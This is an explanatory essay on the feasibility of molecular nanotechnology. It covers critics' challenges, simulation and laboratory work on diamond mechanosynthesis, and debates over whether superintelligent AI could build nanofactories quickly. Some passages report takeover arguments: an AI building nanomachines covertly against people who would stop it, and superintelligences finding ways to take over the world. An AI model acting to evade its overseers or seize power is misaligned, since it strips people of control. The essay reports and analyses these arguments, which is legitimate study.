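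Atoms vibrate at any temperature, in a vacuum as much as in water. The position of a part with stiffness *k* at temperature *T* varies along one direction by about √(*k*ᴮ*T*/*k*), where *k*ᴮ is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives a variation of 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of a carbon–carbon bond, which is precise enough to target a particular atom. A part with a hundredth of that stiffness varies by 0.2 nanometres, more than a whole bond, and will often miss. Proponents therefore insist on stiff materials.

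But stiffness falls when parts are joined in a chain. Ten parts of 10 newtons per metre, mounted end to end, have a combined stiffness of 1 newton per metre, and the position of the last one varies by 0.06 nanometres. This variation is proportional to the square root of absolute temperature, so cooling from room temperature to that of liquid nitrogen, about −196 °C, only halves it.

### Six challenges

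In December 2005 Jones set out his doubts as a research programme. *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, published on Soft Machines, describes six problems and the work needed to resolve each.

| Problem | Work Jones asked for | Do stiff parts in a vacuum help? |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms on the surfaces of parts may rearrange themselves | Quantum calculations of the stability of particular parts | No, bare surfaces rearrange in a vacuum too |
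| Heat makes parts wobble | Simulations of a complete mechanism and its mountings at a realistic temperature | Partly |
| Friction wastes energy and heats the machine | Use of recent research on nanoscale friction | Partly, since clean diamond slides easily |
| The proposed motor is only an outline | A design that specifies every atom | Partly, since the motor needs precise gaps |
| Raw materials have to enter the vacuum | A rigid valve or pump that admits one kind of molecule only | No, the vacuum creates this problem |
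| Nobody has a convincing route from present tools | Experiments with scanning probes, or a concrete plan for getting from soft machines to hard ones | No |

The first problem is that atoms at the surface of a solid may not stay where the designer drew them. A carbon atom inside diamond has four neighbours, but one at a freshly cut surface lacks at least one of them. The unused bonds tend to pair up, which pulls the atoms out of position. Some small diamond clusters form a coating like graphite. Capping the surface with hydrogen prevents much of this, but a tiny gear is nearly all surface, and its curved shape strains the bonds. Jones argued that the software behind the familiar pictures of gears and bearings treated them as stable without testing whether they were.

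On friction, he cited simulations of sliding diamond surfaces in which the losses were much higher than *Nanosystems* had estimated. Even low friction per unit of area can overheat a machine with trillions of sliding parts. But Freitas and Merkle later noted that experimenters had found extremely low friction between sheets of graphite whose atoms don't line up, and they thought good designs could exceed 99% efficiency.

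Jones set an impossible standard when he asked for a valve that keeps out oxygen and water "with 100% efficiency". He himself told a reader, in the discussion under his article, that thermodynamics forbids perfect separation by osmosis. Freitas and Merkle changed the requirement to "nearly 100%". How selective the valve must be depends on how much contamination the factory can tolerate. Making a kilogram of diamond from acetylene, which has two carbon atoms per molecule, takes about 2.5 × 10²⁵ molecules. If one in a trillion is a contaminant, 25 trillion contaminants get in, or one for every 200 of the factory's 5 × 10¹⁵ devices. A fault-tolerant factory could perhaps keep working at that rate, but not if each contaminant permanently disables a device, because most of the devices would have failed after a few hundred kilograms.

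The proponents themselves disagreed about the last problem. Freitas wanted to go straight to diamond, using improved scanning probes. Drexler preferred to start with soft machines that work in water and use them to build harder ones. Jones could not see how anyone would get from soft machines to hard ones, since the two kinds need incompatible surroundings and design principles.

He never claimed to have proved that MNT is impossible. Asked to judge a proposal for a $50 million development programme, he would have rejected it but offered $2 million for two years of preliminary studies. He called the idea that the technology was fifteen years away "simply not credible". He also recalled that the physicist Laurence Eaves, after hearing proponents say of one difficulty after another that it was no showstopper, replied that he didn't see "any show-starters". In 2025 Soft Machines reported little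 progress on the six challenges.

### The National Research Council's review

Meanwhile, the US Congress had asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to determine whether molecular self-assembly was a feasible way to manufacture materials and devices. The council's committee held a workshop in February 2005 and decided to consider more ambitious systems as well. The council published the findings in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006).

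Self-assembly was comparatively easy, and industry already uses it to make membranes and simple sensors. But self-assembly cannot correct errors, so the chance of a perfect product falls as the number of parts rises. If one join in a million goes wrong, a product with a million joins has a 37% chance of being perfect, and one with twenty million has a chance of about two in a billion. Complicated products need something that checks or constrains the assembly, as cells do and as Drexler's factory would.

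The committee declined to give a verdict on Drexler's factory. It agreed that his arguments use accepted science, but it had no experiments to judge them against. A calculation can show that a structure would be stable if it existed, but not necessarily how to make it. The committee concluded that the speed, error rate and efficiency such systems might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

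The committee compared Drexler's work to that of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who published his analysis of space travel by rocket in 1903. The comparison is flattering but suggests a long wait, since Sputnik flew 54 years later. The committee also calculated that if the smallest features on mass-produced chips kept halving in size every five years, they would reach atomic dimensions in about forty years, or around 2046. It did not offer this as a forecast, and making flat patterns that small would still fall far short of building a nanofactory.

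### The Nanofactory Collaboration

Freitas and Merkle were already trying to supply the missing evidence. They had begun working together on the problem in 2000 at Zyvex, a Texas nanotechnology company, and founded the Nanofactory Collaboration in 2001. By 2010 it had 25 participants at 13 institutions in four countries, though some participants did not see their research as leading to a nanofactory.

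The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* lists four capabilities needed to build one. Diamond mechanosynthesis would make small parts by adding or removing a few atoms at a time. Programmable positional assembly would join these parts into components such as motors and arms. Massively parallel assembly would run millions of production lines at once. Nanomechanical design would provide the software and blueprints. The Collaboration projected the first three capabilities by 2023 and commercial nanofactories by 2030, assuming ideal funding, which the project never received.

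Freitas and Merkle compiled a long list of unsolved problems, including most of those their critics Jones and Moriarty had raised. It was published as the Nanofactory Collaboration's *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*. The most urgent item is a microscope that can travel a micrometre and return to within 0.02 to 0.05 nanometres of where it started. Another problem is contamination by stray gas. In a typical ultra-high vacuum, an exposed reactive site lasts about 1,000 seconds, or roughly 17 minutes, before a contaminant lands on it. A machine doing a million operations a second could do a billion in that time, but a person at a microscope could do far fewer.

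A very small chamber would help, because a box of 10,000 cubic micrometres at the same pressure contains, on average, about a third of a stray molecule. The walls and the machinery would still release molecules, as Freitas and Merkle recognised.

### Placing two carbon atoms

The Nanofactory Collaboration did most of its work on computers. One of its papers, published in March 2004 by David Mann and colleagues, examined placing a dimer (two joined carbon atoms) on a diamond surface and leaving it there, which may be the most basic step in building diamond. This directly tests whether the tool sticks to the dimer too strongly to release it.

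Mann and colleagues designed a tool from three small diamond-like cages fused together. They replaced two carbon atoms at its tip with germanium and attached the dimer to the germanium atoms. Germanium bonds to carbon less strongly than carbon bonds to itself, so the dimer should bond more strongly to the diamond than to the tool. They estimated the energies, in electronvolts (eV), using density functional theory, a standard approximation based on the density of electrons throughout a structure. Breaking an ordinary carbon–carbon bond takes between 3 and 4 eV, and the typical thermal energy at room temperature is about 0.03 eV.

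The tool turned out to be stable on its own, and its tip wobbled by less than the length of a bond. But two loaded tools would fuse if they met tip to tip, and if the dimer on one touched the side of another, it would pull off a hydrogen atom and become useless. A factory would therefore have to keep its tools well apart.

Next, the researchers lowered the tool onto the diamond. The dimer bonded to the surface while still attached to the germanium. This lowered the energy by about 3 eV, so the bonding is energetically favorable.

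Withdrawing the tool was harder. Leaving the dimer behind meant overcoming an energy barrier of about 5 eV. The microscope can supply that energy by pulling. At 5 eV per dimer, a kilogram of diamond would take about 5.6 kilowatt-hours, enough to run an electric oven for a few hours. But the dimer can also come away with the tool, which reverses the previous step and takes less energy, and pulling on the tool does not control which of the two happens.

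Mann and colleagues simulated the motion of the atoms as the tool withdrew. The germanium tool failed to leave the dimer behind in four trials out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. They considered the germanium tool's success rate high enough to demonstrate the principle but too low for manufacturing. At one success in five, the chance of placing ten dimers in a row is about one in ten million.

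Two years later Jingping Peng and colleagues, including Freitas and Merkle, published a more detailed analysis of tools based on silicon, germanium and tin. They reported that the germanium tool placed the dimer reliably at room temperature. They also worked out how accurately the operator would have to aim. They found that a row would have fewer defects if the tool placed every second dimer first and then filled the gaps.

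The tool always ended up in the state with more energy, which is odd but possible. Pulling loads both sets of bonds at once, and the set that needs less force breaks first, even if breaking the other would take less energy overall. Still, similar simulations by overlapping teams had gone from succeeding one time in five to succeeding every time, which suggests that the result depended heavily on the method. Jones welcomed the new paper but wanted experiments to check it, and pointed out that it dealt with a single tip and not with thermal noise in a complex machine.

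By September 2007 Freitas and Merkle had analysed 65 reaction sequences and nine tools that could in theory build diamond, graphene and copies of the tools. They also checked for unwanted side reactions. Their work was a serious reply to Smalley's complaint about a short list, but it still consisted entirely of calculations.

### Ten months on diamond

Moriarty had made the same complaint for years. At a public debate in Nottingham in 2005, he told MNT's proponents that nobody had done a single mechanosynthesis experiment, because nobody had mechanically pulled one hydrogen atom off diamond. He was right about diamond, although Oyabu's team had moved silicon atoms this way two years earlier. He also asked practical questions about the germanium tool, such as how an operator would find one microscopic tool with another when a step needed both.

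He began corresponding with Freitas in January 2005, and this led him to try the experiments himself. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration (2008), a British research council awarded him £1.53 million to investigate diamond mechanosynthesis for five years, starting in October 2008. He would have a postdoctoral researcher, four doctoral students and new low-temperature microscopes, and he planned to test the tools and reactions from Freitas and Merkle's calculations.

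The team spent ten months on diamond and obtained a few poorly resolved images. It never tested the planned reactions, because the researchers couldn't see individual atoms on the surface and so couldn't tell whether they had moved one.

Other researchers had already imaged diamond with the STM, which measures an electric current. But the project aimed to cause reactions by force, so Moriarty needed an atomic force microscope, whose probe vibrates just above the surface and changes frequency as the atoms below attract or repel it. Nobody had yet used one to image single atoms on diamond. Another group published the first such images in 2010.

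The probe caused much of the difficulty. Its last few atoms determine what it can image, and they often get damaged. On silicon, the operator can quickly repair the probe by applying a pulse of voltage or pressing it gently into the surface, where it picks up a fresh tip of silicon atoms. Diamond is too hard for that, so Moriarty's team had to move the damaged probe to a piece of metal, repair it there, bring it back to the diamond and start again.

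Preparing the diamond surface was also slow. Experimenters can reliably produce clean silicon with broad, atomically flat terraces by passing a current through it until it reaches about 1,200 °C and then letting it cool. There is no equally simple method for diamond. Freitas and Merkle had chosen diamond because it is stiff and strong, but its hardness was part of what made it difficult to work with in the laboratory.

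After about a year the team switched to silicon, where it did much better. The surface atoms of one common form of silicon sit in tilted pairs, like seesaws, and the researchers used the force of the probe to flip a chosen pair from one position to the other, making a mechanical switch two atoms wide. The team only moved atoms that were already on the surface. CBN Nano Technologies placed its carbon pairs on silicon more than a decade later.

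The attempt on diamond failed before anyone tried the calculated reactions, so it is poor evidence about whether they work. It is better evidence about how long such work takes, because researchers had spent years calculating which tool to use on a surface that no one could yet see properly with the necessary instrument. The Collaboration faded in the early 2010s, and its website now describes the goal of building a nanofactory in the past tense.

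Moriarty remained sceptical. He thought Drexler had chosen his materials in *Nanosystems* carefully, but saw no grounds for extending the method to nearly every element or for expecting it to make large objects out of any material. In the interview that IEEE Spectrum quotes, he said he hoped that by 2040 a person could tell a computer to build a nanostructure and let it handle the details.

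## 2008 to 2024: the argument that a superintelligent AI would build it quickly

Yudkowsky (2008) suggested that a sufficiently fast AI might get from custom-made proteins to molecular nanotechnology in about a week. His chapter appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press book about threats to civilisation. Moriarty's team began its ten months of work on diamond in October of the same year.

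The week would start when the AI could solve the protein folding problem, that is, predict a protein's shape from its sequence. Yudkowsky imagined a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person, so a week would give it about 19,000 years of thinking time. He presented the scenario as just something he had thought of, and supposed that he might think of something better if he had 19,000 years. The schedule leaves almost no time to fix anything that goes wrong in a laboratory.

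### How the order reversed

In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to come before superintelligence, and Kurzweil's 2005 schedule put MNT before human-level AI. In the 2008 chapter, the AI comes first and invents the nanotechnology.

Other writers took a while to connect the two technologies in this way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) listed them as separate dangers of the coming century, MNT because of the weapons it might make possible and superintelligence because its actions could determine humanity's future. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom named technological research, including nanotechnology, as one of the abilities that would make a superintelligence powerful, and he reproduced a version of Yudkowsky's scenario. Like Yudkowsky in 1999, he wanted superintelligence to come first, reasoning that a well-behaved superintelligence could deal with the dangers of nanotechnology,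 whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe.

If superintelligent AI is expected to come before nanotechnology, slow laboratory progress is weaker evidence against explosive change. Drexler's early dates were predictions about human research, and twenty years without an assembler showed that they were wrong. That record can't refute a claim about what a superintelligence would do, though it is still evidence that the problem is hard.

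### What the argument assumes

The best-known version is in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He thinks engineers have analysed MNT well enough to show that physics allows it, so a superintelligence could do at least that much and might well find something better. He calls the machines it would eventually build "diamondoid bacteria", meaning tiny self-copying devices made of much stronger material than living cells.

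The speed-up claim assumes both that the technology is physically possible and that an AI could do most of the design by calculation. Physicists have known the equations that govern electrons and atomic nuclei since the 1920s, and chemistry follows from those equations. On this view, a very good thinker with a very large computer could design a nanofactory by working out what the known laws imply, without discovering any new ones. Yudkowsky had made a similar assumption in 1999, when he thought a 100K file might contain all the missing information.

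The claim also assumes that the AI would need few experiments. *AGI Ruin* holds that minds much smarter than ours could learn from much less evidence than we require. Yudkowsky acknowledges that one bit of information can eliminate at most half the probability spread over the remaining possibilities. Even within this limit, an experiment with two equally likely outcomes supplies one bit, so twenty of them could in principle pick out the right design from about a million (2²⁰).

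But few experiments split the possibilities so evenly. Suppose the AI builds one of the million designs and tests it. The design almost certainly fails, and the failure rules out only a millionth of the possibilities. To get close to one bit per experiment, the AI needs a measurement whose result would divide the candidates roughly in half, and an instrument that can make that measurement. Good scientists already look for such measurements. A superintelligence would presumably be much better at finding them, but it couldn't make one that required a microscope nobody had built.

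Yudkowsky needs this assumption because he also thinks that failure would be expensive. An AI can learn to play Go by losing millions of games, but *AGI Ruin* points out that nobody could afford a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology, so an AI that succeeded would have to rely on abilities it had acquired elsewhere.

Finally, the AI needs tools to start with. Laboratories already make proteins to order, and in the scenario the AI uses them to follow the path from proteins to sturdier machines that Drexler proposed in 1981. This route avoids the slow work of improving microscopes, but it runs into the problem Jones raised in 2005 of getting from soft machines that work in water to hard ones that don't.

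### Estimates from people who had studied the technology

Meanwhile, a few people tried to put dates or probabilities on MNT. Open Philanthropy spoke to five specialists for its 2015 review and reported no scientific consensus about whether the technology is feasible. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, a co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, thought a version powerful enough to change society might take less than a decade, given substantial investment and agreement about how to proceed. Jones, Moriarty and Adam Marblestone, a scientist at MIT who advised Open Philanthropy, all expected it to take longer.

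Even the people interviewed lacked the agreement that Drexler and Phoenix asked for. Drexler, Jones and Marblestone favoured starting with soft biological molecules, while Moriarty was more enthusiastic about scanning probes. The specialists did agree that, unless the work was secret, a sudden jump in dangerous capabilities would be extremely unlikely to surprise anyone watching the field closely. If the speed-up claim is right, such an observer could still be surprised, because years of visible progress might shrink to months.

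Ben Snodin, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, explicitly took AI into account in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (2022). ("EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) He considered "advanced nanotechnology", which includes Drexler's factory and anything else with similar powers. His threshold was roughly a machine that makes its own weight in high-performance products every three days, for no more than $1,000 per kilogram. Three days is about 26 times the 10,000 seconds given in *Nanosystems*.

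Snodin thought there was a 20–70% chance that such a technology is possible. If it is, his median estimate for its arrival was around 2110. He guessed that the field had made about 10% of the necessary progress in 35 years. At that rate it would finish in the 2330s, so his median date already assumed that progress would speed up considerably. He called all these numbers rough and unstable.

For the period up to 2040 he separated two cases. He gave a 1–2% chance that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by then without transformative AI having come first. By transformative AI he meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. For the case in which the AI comes first, he multiplied three guesses:

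16% (transformative AI by 2040) × 50% (the technology is possible) × 40% (it then arrives by 2040) ≈ 3%

Adding the two cases gives a 4–5% chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040. In the futures where transformative AI arrives by then, the chance is 20% (50% × 40%). In the other 84% of futures, it is only about 1–2%. So Snodin thought transformative AI would make the technology roughly ten times more likely by that date.

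Snodin invited readers to substitute their own probabilities, and his 16% for transformative AI by 2040 now looks low. Someone who raises it to 80% and keeps his other numbers, including those about nanotechnology, gets 16% for the AI route instead of 3%. The 40% should probably rise too, since an AI that arrives in 2030 would have ten years to develop the technology by 2040, instead of the two it would have if it arrived in 2038.

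One reader thought even 1–2% was astonishingly high and put the chance below one in 10,000, a figure they considered conservative. The reader argued that no existing research programme would lead to advanced nanotechnology by 2040, and that success would need several successive breakthroughs from a small number of researchers. There was also no profit or arms race to motivate funding for a crash programme. Even a very large programme would have to develop the reactions, the machines and the means of powering and controlling them in about the time it takes to train three successive groups of doctoral students.

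Snodin accepted most of this but doubted that anyone could be 99.99% confident about such a question. His 1–2% estimate came mainly from scenarios in which AI greatly speeds up the relevant science without becoming transformative. The commenter expected machine learning to help little, because the structures in question are unlike anything in the available data. The commenter would also give about a 1% chance to a weaker technology that makes the sort of things biology makes, but perhaps a hundred times more productively. Much of the apparent hundredfold disagreement therefore came from differing expectations about AI and ideas of what would count as success.

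### The physicist's objection

In September 2023 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, the most detailed reply to Yudkowsky's scenario. titotal went through the Nanofactory Collaboration's calculations and asked Moriarty why the work on diamond had failed. titotal guessed that at the 2023 rate of research, MNT would take more than 60 years, if it happened at all.

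titotal considered separately what AI would change. Machine learning could speed up some simulations and make larger ones affordable. If the Nanofactory Collaboration had started with such tools, its researchers might have examined more materials, perhaps including silicon, which would have been of more use to Moriarty. In the laboratory, software could classify images, repair the tip of a microscope and position atoms. But someone would still have to prepare the samples and find out why the last experiment had failed, and titotal doubted that any AI would notice that a careless colleague was contaminating them.

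This part of the post is now dated. It covers roughly the ten years after it was written and assumes no intelligence explosion. At the time, titotal's experience of AI was mostly of using ChatGPT to help with code and paperwork.

The argument about more advanced AI depends less on what 2023 software could do. An AI can play a hundred thousand games of Go in a minute, but a good quantum simulation can take weeks on a supercomputing cluster, and to run experiments the AI would have to wait for people to order and deliver parts and maintain the equipment. Robots might take over the laboratory work, but somebody would first have to build the robots and the laboratory without MNT, which would be a large construction project.

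Others had made similar objections using the history of technology. *Contra EY* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, accepts that AI could become far more intelligent than humanity but predicts that it would need human workers for at least 30 years. In the post's examples, technologies that started from almost nothing took much longer to develop than a project that built on earlier work. The American company Lockheed designed and built a jet fighter in 143 days during the Second World War, but it had decades of work on aircraft behind it. The Wright brothers needed four years to build a successful aeroplane, and mass production took another 23. The first mass-produced vaccine based on messenger RNA came 36 years after researchers first made the material in a laboratory.

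These intervals are a poor measure of how long the laboratory work had to take. They include years when hardly anyone was working on the problem or willing to pay for it. They also depend on the starting point chosen. *Contra EY* counts 40 years from Einstein's theory of relativity to the atomic bomb, but physicists discovered nuclear fission only in December 1938, and the first bomb exploded less than seven years later. A superintelligence could presumably eliminate much of the time that people spent not knowing what to try, but it would have more trouble reducing the time they spent building reactors and separating uranium.

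### Whether it has to work the first time

Another critic argued that no one could build a self-copying nanomachine in a single serious attempt, which is all that Yudkowsky's one-week timeline allows. An AI might learn from far less data than people need, but it would still need some. Engineers can design a new circuit board that works the first time because they know exactly how each component behaves. Nobody has a catalogue of tested components for nanomachines, so the AI would need good laboratories to build prototypes and report in detail how they failed.

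Yudkowsky replied that the same style of reasoning would have ruled out a solution to protein folding. People had told him in 2008 that even a superintelligence couldn't solve it. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a program from the AI company DeepMind that was nowhere near superintelligent, solved it for most ordinary proteins. His scenario had required less than that, only proteins designed to fold predictably, a shortcut Drexler had proposed in 1981.

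He was right about protein folding, and his critics were far off. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out and deposited in a public archive over nearly fifty years, rather than calculating its answers from the laws of physics. Its success supports the idea that an AI can find patterns that make a full simulation unnecessary, but it is much weaker evidence that an AI can do so without experimental data. Mechanosynthesis has no such archive, because hardly anyone has done it.

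The critic's comparison with circuit boards also suggests how the need for experiments might decline. A chip designer uses detailed physics to understand a transistor, then treats it as a simple component when designing a circuit with millions of them. An AI could similarly limit its experiments to a small set of reactions and parts, and calculate the rest.

A short timeline doesn't require the AI to succeed at its first attempt. First-attempt success matters in Yudkowsky's scenario because he imagines an AI acting against people who would stop it if they noticed. An AI working openly, with its owners' money, could fail hundreds of times and still finish within a few years. The critic expected the need for experiments to delay nanomachines by years, which would refute the claim that an AI could build them in a week, but not the claim that it would speed up their development.

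### A million superintelligences

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI, replied to titotal within hours. He agreed that ordinary human science would probably not produce MNT in our lifetimes. But he thought titotal had answered the wrong question, and he wanted to know whether a million superintelligences could produce it in a few years or less.

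Kokotajlo thought there was an 80% chance that some arrangement of atoms would work as a general-purpose, self-copying nanofactory made of diamond-like material, and a 95% chance if it could be made of any material. If a design exists, he was sure that a galactic empire of superintelligences could find it in a million years. The remaining question was how much smaller an effort would be enough. The AIs would need good ideas, experiments and computing power. He expected a million superintelligences to come up with good ideas easily, but he couldn't decide whether experiments or computing power would run out first.

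His overall guess was 50% for "some sort of super powerful nanofactory-like thing" and about 5% for one made of diamond-like material. He admitted that he had made up the 50% and said that, as far as he could tell, titotal's numbers were made up too.

titotal agreed about the galaxy. The two also gave similar odds, above 90%, that something self-copying and more impressive than a bacterium is possible, although titotal had no idea how much more impressive and put the diamond-like version at 10% at most. They disagreed about the few years. titotal expected the construction of a specialised automated laboratory to take longer than that by itself. Kokotajlo thought it might take less than a year, and a few years at most, given the full cooperation of a country's workforce. People would follow the AIs' instructions in the meantime, so he didn't accept that using human hands meant working at a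 human pace.

Allowing any material makes success more likely but reduces what success would achieve. In the same thread, a commenter called Muireall pointed out that stiffness is supposed to let diamond-like machines work predictably, atom by atom. With softer materials, the factory would work much as a cell does, with molecules drifting into place, each step succeeding only some of the time, and a whole system needed for repair and recycling. Such a nanofactory might be very useful and still be far slower than those in *Nanosystems*.

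Kokotajlo later proposed making the guess less arbitrary by spreading the probability over many orders of magnitude of research, because nobody knows how much more MNT requires. For example, he assigned a 5% probability to ten times the research done so far being enough, 5% of the remaining probability to the next factor of ten, and so on. After *n* factors of ten, the chance of success is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

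To use invented numbers, suppose people have so far put 5,000 researcher-years into MNT, and each of a million superintelligences does the work of 100 researchers. In five years the AIs would do 500 million researcher-years of thinking, which is 100,000 times the human total, or five factors of ten. The formula gives a 23% chance. If experiments are the bottleneck and the AIs can run only 1,000 times as many as people have, the chance is 14%. A 50% chance would take between 13 and 14 factors of ten.

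Kokotajlo offered the 5% only as an illustration, so he didn't necessarily contradict himself. At 13% per factor of ten, the same five factors of ten give 50%. But the calculation does show that a million superintelligences are less decisive than they sound if the required effort is so uncertain, and that it matters a lot whether thinking or experiments limit progress.

### How far simulation could replace experiments

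If an AI could simulate everything accurately, it would hardly need a laboratory, but the computing time required rises steeply with the size of the system. In its standard form, density functional theory, the method that Freitas and Merkle's collaborators used, takes time roughly proportional to the cube of the number of atoms. The most trusted method for ordinary molecules, a version of coupled-cluster theory, takes time proportional to the seventh power.

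| Increase in the number of atoms | Increase in cost, cubic scaling | Increase in cost, seventh-power scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 times | 128 times |
| 10 times | 1,000 times | 10 million times |
| 100 times | 1 million times | 100 trillion times |

A millionfold increase in computing power therefore lets a chemist model a system 100 times larger with the faster method, but only about seven times larger with the more accurate one. These figures are for a single arrangement of the atoms. To follow a reaction as it happens, the computer has to recalculate the forces about once per femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) of simulated time. If a molecular machine performs a million operations per second, each operation lasts a microsecond and takes a billion such steps to simulate.

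Designers need quantum mechanics to simulate only the tip of a tool and the nearby surface, because bonds form and break only there. That calculation might cover a hundred atoms or so, whereas simulating an entire nanofactory this way looks hopeless. For the arms and gears, designers can use models that treat bonds as springs and take much less computation, provided the parts are stiff and don't react with each other.

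The scaling can also be improved. Chemists have found versions of the computationally demanding method whose computing time grows almost in proportion to the number of atoms in large molecules, because distant electrons barely affect one another. They also train neural networks on accurate calculations, then use the networks to get similar answers with far less computation. A superintelligence would surely find further improvements. Money could also buy eight or 128 computers in place of one.

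Accuracy is the harder problem. At room temperature, the ratio between the rates of a wanted and an unwanted reaction depends roughly on e^(Δ*E*/*k*ᴮ*T*), where Δ*E* is the difference between their energy barriers and *k*ᴮ*T* is about 0.026 eV. An error of 0.1 eV in Δ*E* changes the predicted ratio about fiftyfold. An error of 0.3 eV, which is not unusual for methods that need less computation, changes it about 100,000-fold. A tool predicted to make one mistake in a trillion might then make one in ten million.

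Engineers usually deal with this by leaving a margin. An error rate of one in a trillion requires a Δ*E* of about 0.7 eV, so if the calculation could be wrong by 0.3 eV, the designer can use only reactions with a predicted difference of at least 1 eV. This is a good argument for the speed-up claim, because the AI needn't predict every reaction precisely if enough reactions have comfortable margins to build the intended product. But this returns to Smalley's question of whether the short list of reactions is enough, and requiring a margin makes that list shorter.

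The head of one company trying to build MNT doubts that an AI could work out how to do it by thinking alone. In their experience, the available programs are not accurate enough to find reliable reactions for building diamond-like structures, and experimental results often differ from simulations that took weeks. An AI could invent a faster approximation, but it would need new measurements to check it. Without them, it might end up with many models that fit the published data equally well but make different predictions about the reactions that matter.

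An AI can partly overcome this by checking fast methods against ones that need more computation on small systems, where the slower methods are very reliable. But it can't check its assumptions about the laboratory that way. Even a perfect simulation of the planned reactions would not have revealed the practical problems that kept Moriarty's team from succeeding with diamond.

### How much laboratory time is left

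Suppose a project spends 25% of its time on thinking and 75% on laboratory experiments done one after another. An AI that thinks infinitely fast would eliminate only the thinking time, which would cut titotal's 60 years to 45. The general rule, known in computer science as Amdahl's law, is that speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part took.

The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the AI changes nothing about the laboratory. Some experiments have to wait for the result of an earlier one. Others happen in sequence only because the team has a single microscope, and these could run at the same time if there were more microscopes. Suppose the 45 years of laboratory work divide equally between the two kinds. The table applies a series of improvements, each added to the ones above it.

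| Improvement | Thinking (years) | Experiments that can run in parallel (years) | Experiments that must wait for earlier results (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 60 |
| Unlimited thinking speed | 0 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 45 |
| 100 laboratories | 0 | 0.2 | 22.5 | 22.7 |
| A fifth as many experiments | 0 | Under 0.1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Each experiment takes half as long | 0 | Under 0.1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

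The proportions are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. Unlimited intelligence saves surprisingly little time if the laboratory stays the same. A hundred laboratories cut the time in half again, and a thousand would save only another couple of months. After that, nearly all the remaining time is spent on experiments that must be done one after another, so the project can finish in a few years only if the AI needs far fewer of them or can do each one much faster.

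So the speed-up claim depends mainly on how well a superintelligence could choose experiments. A fivefold reduction seems plausible, because human researchers follow many false leads. An AI that had studied the microscopes as carefully as the chemistry might have skipped diamond and started with silicon. Better simulations would also help, since an experimenter can use even an unreliable calculation to choose which of a thousand reactions to try first.

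Halving the time per experiment may be harder than it looks, because some delays are physical. *Contra EY* quotes a commenter who says that a computer chip takes 14 to 24 weeks to pass through a factory that already has the right machines. If each new generation of molecular tools required a new chip, three years would allow six to eleven generations. An AI might shorten the process, but it would have to redesign the equipment and wait for someone to install it. Proteins are quicker to make, which is one reason Yudkowsky's scenario begins with them.

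The table also leaves out the time needed to build the hundred laboratories. If that takes two years, which Kokotajlo thought possible, the final total rises from 2.3 years to 4.3. If it takes ten, as titotal might expect, MNT arrives after about twelve. Twelve years is still only a fifth of the original 60, so someone can doubt that AI would build a nanofactory within a year or two and still think it would bring the technology forward by decades. All of these figures depend on the technology being possible.

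Snodin took a similar view in a comment on titotal's post. He expected that if AI accelerated all of technology, MNT would arrive after many easier inventions because it is so difficult, though it might still arrive soon in calendar time. Kokotajlo conceded much the same while defending the claim that AI would speed up nanotechnology. He wrote that if nanotechnology took a million superintelligences ten years or more, they would probably have found better ways to take over the world by then.

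## 2020 to 2026: what AI has done for molecular engineering

Existing AI has already taken on several of the tasks that molecular nanotechnology would require. In March 2024, Drexler argued in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, had removed the obstacle that held up the protein route he proposed in 1981.

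He writes that the chain of developments "remains long" and runs from protein engineering through several more generations of materials and devices. He expects design to be the bottleneck again, and the pace to depend on AI.

Although he is the best-known advocate of MNT, he also comes close to rejecting the claim that transforming the world depends on it. In the same article he calls AI "pivotal" and physical technologies "secondary", because more ordinary advances in robotics, production and automated research would have broadly similar effects.

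### From proteins to a molecular printer

The next major machine on Drexler's route is a molecular 3D printer. Large biological molecules would assemble themselves in water into a frame with moving parts and stepper motors, which advance by a fixed amount at each command. An outside controller would use the motors to select a site, and a building block from the surrounding liquid would attach only there.

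Drexler (2015) told a US Department of Energy workshop that the printer needs a variety of compatible building blocks, a mechanism that selects where each one binds, a low error rate and a reasonable speed. Chemists would make the atomically precise blocks beforehand, so the printer would never have to handle single atoms.

As in the 1981 plan, each generation of machines would help build a stiffer one, until the machinery could make dense, diamond-like solids. In *MSEP*, a 2025 post about a design tool, Drexler calls the path to the printer "clear in outline" but says nobody has described the paths beyond it in detail.

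| Step | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Design proteins that fold as intended | Done for many shapes |
| Design proteins that speed up a chosen reaction | Done for several reactions |
| Design moving parts | Hinges, switches, a rotor on an axle and simple walkers exist separately |
| Combine the parts into a printer | Not done |
| Print stiffer materials and use them in better machines | Not done |
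| Build machines that make diamond-like solids | Not done |

### How protein design works

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually a few hundred long, drawn from 20 standard kinds. To predict its folded shape, AlphaFold 2 compares its sequence with related sequences from other species. If two positions tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to suit the other. AlphaFold 2 combines these clues with patterns from known structures, then predicts each atom's position and estimates how reliable that prediction is.

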